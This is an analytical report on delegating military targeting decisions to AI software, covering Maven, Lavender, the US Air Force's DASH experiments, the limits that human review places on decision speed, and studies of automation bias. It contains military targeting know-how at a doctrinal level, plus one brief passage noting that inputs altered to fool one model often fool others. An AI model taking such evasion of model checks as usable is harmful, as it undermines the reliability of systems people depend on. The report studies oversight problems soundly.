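# Human-machine teaming in military decisions: what can be delegated when decision cycles shrink to seconds

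## What does it mean to delegate a military decision to a machine?

Human-machine teaming in military decisions means dividing a decision between people and machines and setting who may act, who must approve and who may stop the action. Armed forces have worked this way for decades. In the 1980s the United States fielded two air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator switched that mode on. Newer software does much more of the work of a headquarters, including collecting intelligence, proposing targets and passing fire orders to artillery units.

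A commander delegates a decision by giving someone else the authority to make it. The term is less clear when applied to software, because a program's output can determine the outcome even when a person formally makes the decision.

### The decision cycle and the targeting cycle

Military writers usually describe decision-making as a loop. In the OODA loop, or decision cycle, of US Air Force colonel John Boyd, a force observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then observes the result and begins again. The idea appeals to soldiers because the side that completes the loop sooner acts while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has passed.

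The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the decision cycle for strikes. Staffs find a possible target, identify it, nominate it for attack, and review and approve the nomination. A unit then attacks, and someone assesses the damage. For targets that appear without warning, US doctrine has a shorter list of six steps, which The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* reprints: find, fix (determine the target's location), track, target, engage and assess.

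*Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, Palmer's winning entry in a 2024 US Air Force essay contest, gives the example of a single suspicious drone. A radar station detects the drone and reports it to the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign. An officer with identification authority checks it against criteria set by the air defence commander. If it meets them, the holder of commit authority can send an aircraft or other defender towards it, and the holder of engagement authority gives permission to fire. The radar contact counts as observing, the identification as orienting, and the two permissions as deciding. Each drone therefore requires three human judgements before anyone shoots, any of which can halt the process. Palmer worries that if an enemy sends many drones to different parts of the theatre at once, the same few officers must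 run all the kill chains in parallel.

Attacking the drone is dynamic targeting, which covers targets that a force finds or selects too late to plan for. Deliberate targeting covers the rest. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating the two with moving and fixed targets, because the difference is whether there is time to put the target into a plan. For U.S. air forces, that plan is the air tasking order, which assigns all missions for a 24-hour day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) sets out the 72-hour schedule for producing the order, in which some stages overlap.

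| Stage | Hours before the missions start | What people settle |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | What the air campaign should achieve that day |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Which targets go on the list, and in what order |
| Weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Which weapon suits each target, and which aircraft and crew deliver it |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Refuelling, callsigns, radio frequencies, airspace |
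| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Changes as events unfold |
| Assessment | During and after | What the strikes achieved |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors repeatedly saw this schedule frustrate General Tommy Franks, who had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had become urgent. The pressure to shorten the cycle therefore extends beyond missile defense to planning that takes days.

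Who decides depends on the level of the decision. At the tactical level, crews and unit commanders decide whether to fire in a particular engagement. At the operational level, the commander of a corps or an air campaign decides which targets matter, in what order, and with which forces. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior officers decide whether to fight, for what ends, and whether to risk escalation, which raises the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict. The levels can overlap. In Palmer's example, the commander of the whole air campaign holds the authority to fire on a single drone, and if that drone belonged to a country not yet in the war, a head of government might have to make the decision.

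### Informing, recommending and acting

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. These systems can serve every level of command. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe one that would show an air defender the nearby threats and the units able to intercept them, and would alert a regional commander to unusual enemy behaviour and suggest ways to deter it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the uses into descriptive (organising and presenting data), predictive (finding patterns and estimating what comes next) and prescriptive (advising on a course of action).

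In the drone example, a system that informs plots the drone's position, speed and heading on a screen. A system that makes recommendations labels it hostile and puts a particular missile battery at the top of a list. A system that acts fires the missile. The step from informing to recommending matters even though a person still decides, because an officer who sees "hostile" beside the track has to find a reason to disagree, possibly within seconds, instead of forming a view from the track alone. Even a system that only informs selects what the officer sees, so if it filters out the track as a bird, nobody makes a decision about it.

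Some of the actions delegated to machines are clerical. Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision-support system, sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after a human approves the strike. Having a machine carry out a person's decision delegates much less than having it make the decision.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US definition is nearly the same and includes weapons that an operator supervises, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon, in US usage, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Governments and companies use these terms loosely, and the hardware alone does not determine which one applies.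 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators in the field make the final decision on each attack.

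The usual shorthand for such arrangements is the position of the human relative to the loop:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action.
- With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the action after activation.

In-the-loop systems correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and on-the-loop systems to its operator-supervised one. In practice, they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the officer watching the drone is distracted, an in-the-loop system holds fire, while an on-the-loop system shoots. Both depend on the review window, the time a person has to examine the machine's output before the system acts or the chance to act passes. Bode notes that a supervisor on the loop may have only a time-limited veto.

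In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) define teaming as a process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, the operator's rules limit where a drone may go and what it may do, and the drone's classification of targets alters what the operator does next. An artillery piece, by contrast, is a tool, because its user knows what it will do. Full autonomy also falls outside their definition, since human and machine no longer depend on each other. They argue for teaming on the grounds that people handle context better and machines handle volume, speed and repetition better, so each can cover the other's weakness. Bode is sceptical of this division. Giving a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, and the best documented is that people are poor at staying alert while they watch an automated process.

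### Formal and effective delegation

A military decision can be delegated to a machine formally or in practice. Delegation is formal when someone gives the machine authority to act, as when a ship's crew switches Aegis to automatic engagement. A decision is delegated in practice when a person approves each action without really examining it, because they have too little time, cannot see the data behind the recommendation, or have come to trust the system. An organisation chart would still show a human in the loop, but Bode argues that this person risks giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely, and it grows stronger under pressure and stress.

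The best-known example comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military used Lavender, a system that identified people as suspected Hamas members. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary by the defence analyst Peter Layton, describes how personnel approved each target, often after considering it for only 20 seconds. They reportedly treated Lavender's output as equal to a human's, which gave the system an "implicit decision-making authority".

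A comparison in a UK government concept note of May 2024 helps distinguish real approval from nominal approval. A driver who doubts the navigation system can look out of the window and read the street name, a quick check that doesn't depend on the machine. An officer who approves a name on a list without independent information about the person has no such check, and more time for review would not provide one.

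People can therefore keep more influence under formal delegation than under effective delegation. A captain who studies the air traffic, picks an empty stretch of sea and switches on automatic engagement for an hour has thought about what the weapon may hit. An officer who clicks through forty recommendations in an afternoon may not have thought about any of them.

### Human delegates and software delegates

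No commander takes every decision personally. Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom subordinates may use force, and who may authorise it. Standing orders do the same for recurring situations. If a captain's orders allow fire on any aircraft that comes within a set distance and ignores warnings, the captain still decides whether to shoot, but a superior has already settled most of the question. An advance authorisation is a human decision of this kind that lets a machine act later within stated bounds.

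US air defence doctrine allows delegation, but only to a point. In Palmer's account, the air defence commander can hand commit authority to others and can divide the theatre among regional or sector commanders. Doctrine gives those commanders no way to delegate further, and Palmer argues that adding another human layer would only move the bottleneck down one level. He proposes that commanders choose a mode (human in, on or out of the loop) for each authority, announce it in the written instructions they already issue to the force, and change it by voice if a swarm appears. People would keep ultimate responsibility, and they would keep closer control where the rules of engagement are restrictive or the target is of high value. This is one officer's proposal rather than doctrine, but it would need little new paperwork.

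The paperwork hides some real differences between human and software delegates, starting with punishment. A lieutenant knows that firing unlawfully can lead to loss of command or prison, whereas software cannot be punished. The UK note says it is unclear who is responsible for a model's errors and how far back along the chain of development the blame should go. The standard military answer, which Palmer shares, is that the humans who use the system remain responsible. That answer is most convincing when the officer could foresee what the system would do. Under effective delegation, it blames somebody who had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

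Software may also fail in the same way everywhere at once. A hundred copies of one program given the same misleading input are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a hundred lieutenants in a confusing situation will misread it in various ways, and some will read it correctly. Software is already distributed on a large scale, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for Maven. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that developers train such software instead of programming it, and that nobody can reliably predict its behaviour outside the conditions of its training. Using different programs may not help much. According to the UK note, an input that an attacker has altered to fool one model can often fool another, even one whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. The note adds that military models with private, better-protected training data may be less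 exposed than the examples in the research literature, so it is uncertain how far the danger applies to fielded systems. Human forces have shared failings too, because everyone in an army learns the same doctrine and rank discourages dissent.

An investigator can also ask the lieutenant why she fired and compare her answer with what others saw. Many machine-learning systems provide no comparable explanation, because even the scientists who build them find it hard to interpret how an input led to an output. Human explanations are far from perfect, and the UK note itself cites more than a hundred known cognitive biases. But armies and courts have long practice in questioning people, and a commander can correct a subordinate by talking to her.

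The same gap matters before the shot, because a good subordinate notices when an order no longer fits its purpose. Just Security's article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may attack them one by one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to stop or obtain further input from its operator if it cannot finish an engagement within its time, area and other constraints. A machine can measure time and area fairly easily, but to judge whether scattered tanks are still the formation that the commander approved, it would have to work out what the commander meant.

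### The demand for speed and the demand for a human decision

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools could turn work that took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. These two promises are in tension. The military argument, as Palmer makes it, is that as long as humans make the decisions, they will be the limiting factor in the loop, and an opponent can exploit the delay. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reports a related complaint from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said in a speech on 30 September 2026 that the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it. Pressure to keep humans in control comes from the law of war, the demand for "meaningful human control" (real human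 influence over the use of force, a standard with no agreed definition) and legislators such as Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that his amendment to the annual US defence bill would keep humans in authority over lethal force. An officer who takes ten minutes to approve a strike in a process that otherwise takes ten seconds holds up the whole force, perhaps under fire, but one who keeps pace with the machine may no longer be making a decision.

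## How much time has AI taken out of military decision cycles?

Staffs spend most of a targeting cycle collecting and comparing reports, copying them into lists, asking other units which weapons they have, and typing orders. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, called the Army's firing process without software "manual and riddled with inefficiencies".

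Air planning has the same problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for CSET in July 2026, say staffs have mostly drawn up the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor connections often force each headquarters to keep its own copy, and someone must then reconcile them. A planner with an outdated copy may not know that a target has since moved to the no-strike list. If a target needs an unusual weapon, planners must check with a flying unit whether the weapon, a suitable aircraft and a crew are available. They then fit every bomber, escort and tanker into one schedule, in which moving a single aircraft can disrupt many other missions.

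### What the software does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a modern decision-support system by six functions, each of which replaces some of this work.

| Function | What the software does | Work it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Gathers sensor reports, images, unit positions and supply data into one store and keeps it current | Collecting and matching reports |
| Generate | Produces information for each user's job, such as a ranked list of threats with a unit suggested for each | Nominating targets and pairing them with weapons |
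| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and rearrange the order of work | Preparing slides and briefings |
| Automate | Writes formatted orders and sends them once a person approves | Drafting and sending orders |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same data, filtered by clearance | Reconciling different versions of a list |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older military systems | Retyping data from one system into another |

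Most of these functions save clerical time. The "generate" function goes further, because a ranked list of threats with a unit beside each one already contains much of the decision. The two authors doubt that software can reliably choose the weapons for an air strike or plan the mission's tactics, and they would have it assemble the information for experienced planners instead.

They also expect writing the software to be easier than getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' spreadsheets. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to open up such data.

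### Maven's record

The best-known figure for the gains comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters designed for rapid deployment. The corps' first test of Maven Smart System, in August 2020, went poorly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022 the corps could do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, the corps used Maven to match the efficiency of the cell that had handled urgent targets in Iraq, but it did so in exercises, while the cell worked in a war. Researchers from CSET and Johns Hopkins University studied the corps' work, so the figure has some research behind it, but it counts people rather than minutes. Sensors and networks also improved between 2003 and 2022, and the comparison cannot separate their contribution from Maven's.

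The public evidence of time saved consists mostly of claims by senior officers. General John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps said in 2024 that a "target pass" now took less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported. His claim was based on the Scarlet Dragon exercise, in which software identifies possible targets and staff pass them digitally to a shooter, according to MeriTalk. That time probably excludes any debate over whether to attack.

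Admiral Cooper also claimed that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or days into ones that take seconds. He posted this on X in March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, but did not say which processes he meant or how long they took before and after the tools were introduced.

The number of strikes in that campaign offers indirect evidence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first-day total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it says was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they count different things. A first-day total also depends on how many targets staffs prepared before the war and how many aircraft and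 missiles were within range, and it does not measure how many strikes hit the right target.

The Pentagon is adopting Maven without waiting for better figures on how much time it saves. The admiral whose agency ran Maven said it had 20,000 active users by 2025. In April 2026 the department was pushing to make it a program of record, which would give it a lasting place in the budget, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

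### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025. In each two-week round, programmers work with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, to write software that the managers try in a simulation. An Air Force model divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The first three rounds each covered one function.

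DASH 1 tested AI software that helps crews decide how to respond to something on the battlefield, for example by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote the software, MilitarySpot reports, and US and Canadian personnel used it. They worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Decisions came seven times faster with the software, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The crews also handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, while the machines' error rate was about the same as the humans'. Since the AI run came second, practice may explain some of the gain.

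In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part, and the options included Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers that Air Force personnel rarely work with. One airman said the process took about 10 minutes without software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that a machine recommendation took under 10 seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at sixteenfold, but a cut from 10 minutes to 10 seconds would be sixtyfold, so the figures must use different baselines or cover different parts of the task.

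In DASH 2, the tools were about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that above 90%. Battle managers also saw the tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a message.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could read them all, so the software ranked them according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. In practice, the ranking determines which options a person considers.

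DASH 3, in September 2025, asked for complete courses of action, with routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. The tasks ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Six companies and one military team supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

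- People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid".
- Machines took less than a minute and were "up to 90% faster", and 97% of the best tool's options passed.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Henley does not say who judged them, what counted as valid or how many were scored, so an outsider cannot tell whether 48% reflects poor plans or a strict standard. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. An average for the tools, or a score for the best human crew, would be more informative. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

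Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but unlike the software, people under pressure forgot what was in them. The developers of the 97% tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text into a form it could use, and an army at war may not have time for that.

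None of the tools was ready for operational use. Developing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, which they surely do not, cutting the time for that step by 90% would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

In its next experiment, in May 2026, the Air Force addressed part of that problem by chaining the functions from the first three rounds, so that crews made several linked decisions. The tools came from different companies, and members of the Space Force joined the crews. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that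 Ohlund claimed a significant acceleration but said the data analysis was still under way. In the latest round, a member of the Space Force led the operators. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) mentions data on their workload but gives no times.

The DASH results are measurements of narrow tasks, mostly from preliminary analyses that the Air Force published about its own programme. They are fairly convincing evidence that software can draft options much faster than people. The evidence that those options are better is weaker, and none of the rounds timed a whole targeting cycle.

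### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could do for air planning what Maven did for artillery. Nobody has built the system they propose, so the time savings they describe are projections. The steps they would speed up take 60 of the 72 hours in the planning cycle. Scheduling aircraft against targets now takes 12 to 18 hours. They estimate that software could produce a schedule in minutes and that people could review and revise it in a few hours. Writing the orders now takes six hours, and would take only as long as someone needed to check and approve them.

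The stages overlap, so their savings cannot simply be added together. The scheduling estimate draws on software that parcel companies use to plan deliveries, which does not have to account for air defences. The first missions start 12 hours after the order is finished, and producing the order faster would not remove whatever time crews need to prepare.

The added flexibility might matter more than the shorter schedule. Planners now close the target list 36 hours before missions start, because a late addition forces changes throughout the plan. Software that quickly recalculated the plan could let a commander swap in several dozen urgent targets the day before, which General Franks could not do in 2003.

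### Why pressure moves to the human step

Suppose a targeting cycle takes 10 hours, of which a person spends 30 minutes reviewing the target. Software takes over the other 9.5 hours of work and does it 100 times faster. The new length of the cycle is the review time plus the remaining time divided by the speed-up:

30 + (570 ÷ 100) = 35.7 minutes

The software is 100 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about 17 times faster because review still takes 30 minutes. Review now takes up 84% of the cycle, up from 5%. Even if the software worked instantly, the cycle would be only 20 times faster than it was originally. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

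| Human review | Speed of the other work | Whole cycle | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | As before | 10 hours | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 100 times faster | 36 minutes | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 times faster | 31 minutes | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 100 times faster | 21 minutes | 72% |
| 20 seconds | 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 6% |
| 2 hours | 100 times faster | 2 hours 6 minutes | 95% |

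Once the software is 100 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves five minutes, while halving the review saves 15. A commander who wants a shorter cycle will therefore try to shorten the review next. Cutting it to 20 seconds, the time that personnel reportedly often spent on a Lavender target, reduces the cycle to six minutes.

The number of targets adds a second pressure. According to the 2024 CSET study, the ultimate goal for Maven and its users was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If each decision needed a 30-minute review, 500 people would have to work at the same time. A cell of 20 people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a commander reviewing them all alone would have less than four seconds. Extra reviewers can relieve this pressure, but they cannot shorten the wait for any single target, and hiring them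 would undo the staff savings for which the Army praises Maven.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of such systems. Leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need. A headquarters that has cut its staff on that basis will also cope badly if the software fails. Automation bias makes the danger worse because staff may stop cross-checking information they assume the system has already checked.

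The vocabulary is changing too. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says that a human in the loop helps to create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Under the usual definitions, that person is still in the loop, because the machine needs approval to proceed. But Ohlund's distinction does reflect how much of the thinking the person does.

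A commander can speed up the cycle without shortening the review. In the last row of the table, the reviewer gets four times as long as before, and the cycle still takes about a fifth of its original time. For ammunition resupply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that staffs could spend the saved time examining plans and exploring alternatives. Whether commanders would do the same for strikes depends largely on what they think the enemy is doing.

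### Does speed give an advantage?

The military case for speed, as in Boyd's decision cycle, rests on being faster than the opponent, so a 36-minute cycle is no advantage against an enemy who needs 20 minutes. Each side therefore has a reason to trim its human review if it expects the other to do so, even if both would rather keep it. Ukraine and Israel already use AI decision-support systems in war and China is experimenting with them, so the concern is not purely hypothetical.

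The argument assumes that the faster side has read the situation correctly. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its planners had mistaken the building for another, and with a faster cycle they would only have bombed it sooner. Software adds new sources of error. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an image classifier trained to recognise tanks in European or winter landscapes that then has to find them in a desert. Such a program can report a wrong answer with high confidence, and operators generally lack tools that would warn them. But speed and accuracy do not always conflict. A shared target list that updates immediately is faster to use than a pile of spreadsheets and makes an air strike on a protected site less likely.

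A fast decision also helps little if the force cannot carry it out. Artillery units that receive fire orders more quickly will run out of ammunition sooner, and the Army still plans resupply largely through emails, calls and manual orders, using stock reports reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Lack of authority can be another limit. Ohlund notes that an Air Force battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. If software prepares ten times as many options, they will still have to wait for the general's decision.

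These objections limit the case for speed but don't refute it. The DASH results can't settle the question, because the Air Force measured how fast crews produced options, how many they produced and how good the options were, but did not report whether the faster side would have won. The case for speed is strongest when the chance to act will soon pass. A ship's crew with 40 seconds before a missile hits cannot wait for a 30-minute review. But an enemy headquarters building will usually still be there half an hour later, and a commander who skips the review may lose the last chance to notice that it is the wrong building.

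## Can a person judge a machine's recommendation in seconds?

The time a reviewer can give each recommendation depends on how many reviewers there are, how long they work and how many items arrive:

seconds per item = (reviewers × seconds available) ÷ items

Ten reviewers on a 12-hour shift have 432,000 seconds between them. If software sends them 1,000 nominations, they have about seven minutes for each one. If it sends 10,000, they have about 43 seconds. Both figures assume that nobody eats, rests or consults a colleague.

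The table below uses invented error rates to show how shortening a check from seven minutes to 43 seconds might let more wrong nominations through. It assumes that one nomination in ten is wrong, that the longer check catches 80% of the wrong ones and the shorter check 30%, and that each check also rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | 1,000 nominations | 10,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 432 seconds | 43 seconds |
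| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations that reviewers catch | 80 | 300 |
| Wrong nominations that reviewers approve | 20 | 700 |
| Correct nominations that reviewers reject | 45 | 450 |
| Share of the approved list that is wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |

Nominations rise tenfold, but wrong approvals rise 35-fold because each check is also weaker.

Real reviewers may not spread their time evenly. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), volunteers had two minutes to sort 6, 9, 12 or 15 moving contacts on a simulated radar screen into hostile and non-hostile. For each contact, they clicked to see its speed, altitude and other details, then worked through a decision tree, which took 9 to 15 seconds. The results roughly fit a model in which a person judges ten contacts properly and never gets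 to the rest, which the computer then labels at random. A person who follows the tree correctly will flag 87% of hostile contacts and about 5% of harmless ones. With 15 contacts, the model implies that these rates become about 75% and 20%. The researchers kept data from only 18 of the 28 volunteers and dropped those who finished less than 55% of the work, so the results leave out the people who coped worst.

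If the ten reviewers behaved like these volunteers, they would check 1,000 nominations properly and never open the other 9,000. If the system let unopened nominations go ahead, 920 wrong ones would go through in total. If it let them lapse, only 20 wrong ones would go through, but the force would also lose 8,100 correct ones.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly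 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with moderate familiarity know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits.

Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. In untimed practice rounds, participants identified just over half the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants also deferred to a human analyst, and did so slightly more often than to the algorithm when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

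Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. This time they separated switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with the statistical model were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

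A much more common mistake was algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a machine. Cadets made this mistake in 44.4% of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them, and civilians in 45.1%. The cadets may therefore have been more stubborn than the civilians as well as more discerning. There is some evidence that they were discerning, since they switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while this difference barely affected the civilians.

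Neither aircraft experiment isolates the effect of time, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*, though in medicine. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. In about 7% of the AI-assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one.

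Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The AI still improved overall accuracy and partly offset the harm the time limit did to unaided judgement. Some earlier studies found that hurried people rely on automation more, while others found that they rely on it less.

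### Judging a target in two and a half seconds

A British group with defence ministry funding has studied much shorter review windows. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 volunteers watch a virtual landscape from a drone in poor light. Whenever an object came into view, a marker turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The volunteers, who had been told that the AI made mistakes, had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. One version of the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about a second longer and was right 90% of the time.

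| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| AI's own accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's overall accuracy (calculated) | about 79% | about 87% |

The researchers conclude that people follow instant advice blindly, while a delay lets them form their own view. That is plausible, but the two versions of the AI also differed in reliability, and some people may have answered before the slow AI's colour appeared. The paper also describes its test blocks in two inconsistent ways, so its exact numbers may be unreliable.

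The last row of the table, which weights people's accuracy by how often each AI was right, suggests that a person with 2.5 seconds to decide added almost nothing to the fast AI's accuracy and slightly reduced the slow one's. People caught 61% of the slow AI's mistakes but overturned nearly 10% of its correct answers, which were nine times as common as its mistakes.

More generally, a review raises accuracy only if

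e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. With the figures for the slow AI, the machine would have to be wrong about 14% of the time before the review helped. As machines improve, reviewers have to improve too, or they start to do more harm than good by this measure.

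Accuracy is a poor measure for strikes, though. In the invented example, the hurried reviewers reject 450 correct nominations and 300 wrong ones. This lowers their accuracy, but a commander might accept that if the wrong nominations are family homes and the correct ones are trucks that another patrol will find tomorrow.

Adding reviewers does not reliably solve the problem either. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier version of the drone task, found that wrong cues in poor light reduced individual accuracy to 43.5%. A simulated majority vote, combining the separate answers of eight people, was right only 42.6% of the time. Voting works when people make different mistakes, but here the same wrong colour had misled them all. With correct cues, the same kind of vote reached 99%. Groups did better in the 2026 experiment. When the researchers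 weighted answers by response time, simulated teams of eight reached 74% accuracy when the fast AI was wrong and 100% when the slow AI was wrong.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments were not under fire, and their decisions could not kill anyone. The West Point cadets spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The radar volunteers could rest after every two-minute round, whereas a targeting cell may work through the night for weeks. None of the participants had a superior officer pressing them to finish a target list.

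It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Participants with nothing at stake may accept advice without checking it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks to online workers who had no stake in them and who earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work that resembled their own, and three other studies of this kind found only weak evidence of the bias. On this evidence, trained officers who care about the outcome should do better than the public.

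On the other hand, the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to stay alert. A fielded system might be wrong once in fifty. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An officer who has approved 200 correct nominations in a row is worse placed to notice the next wrong one than a cadet who has just seen the AI fail.

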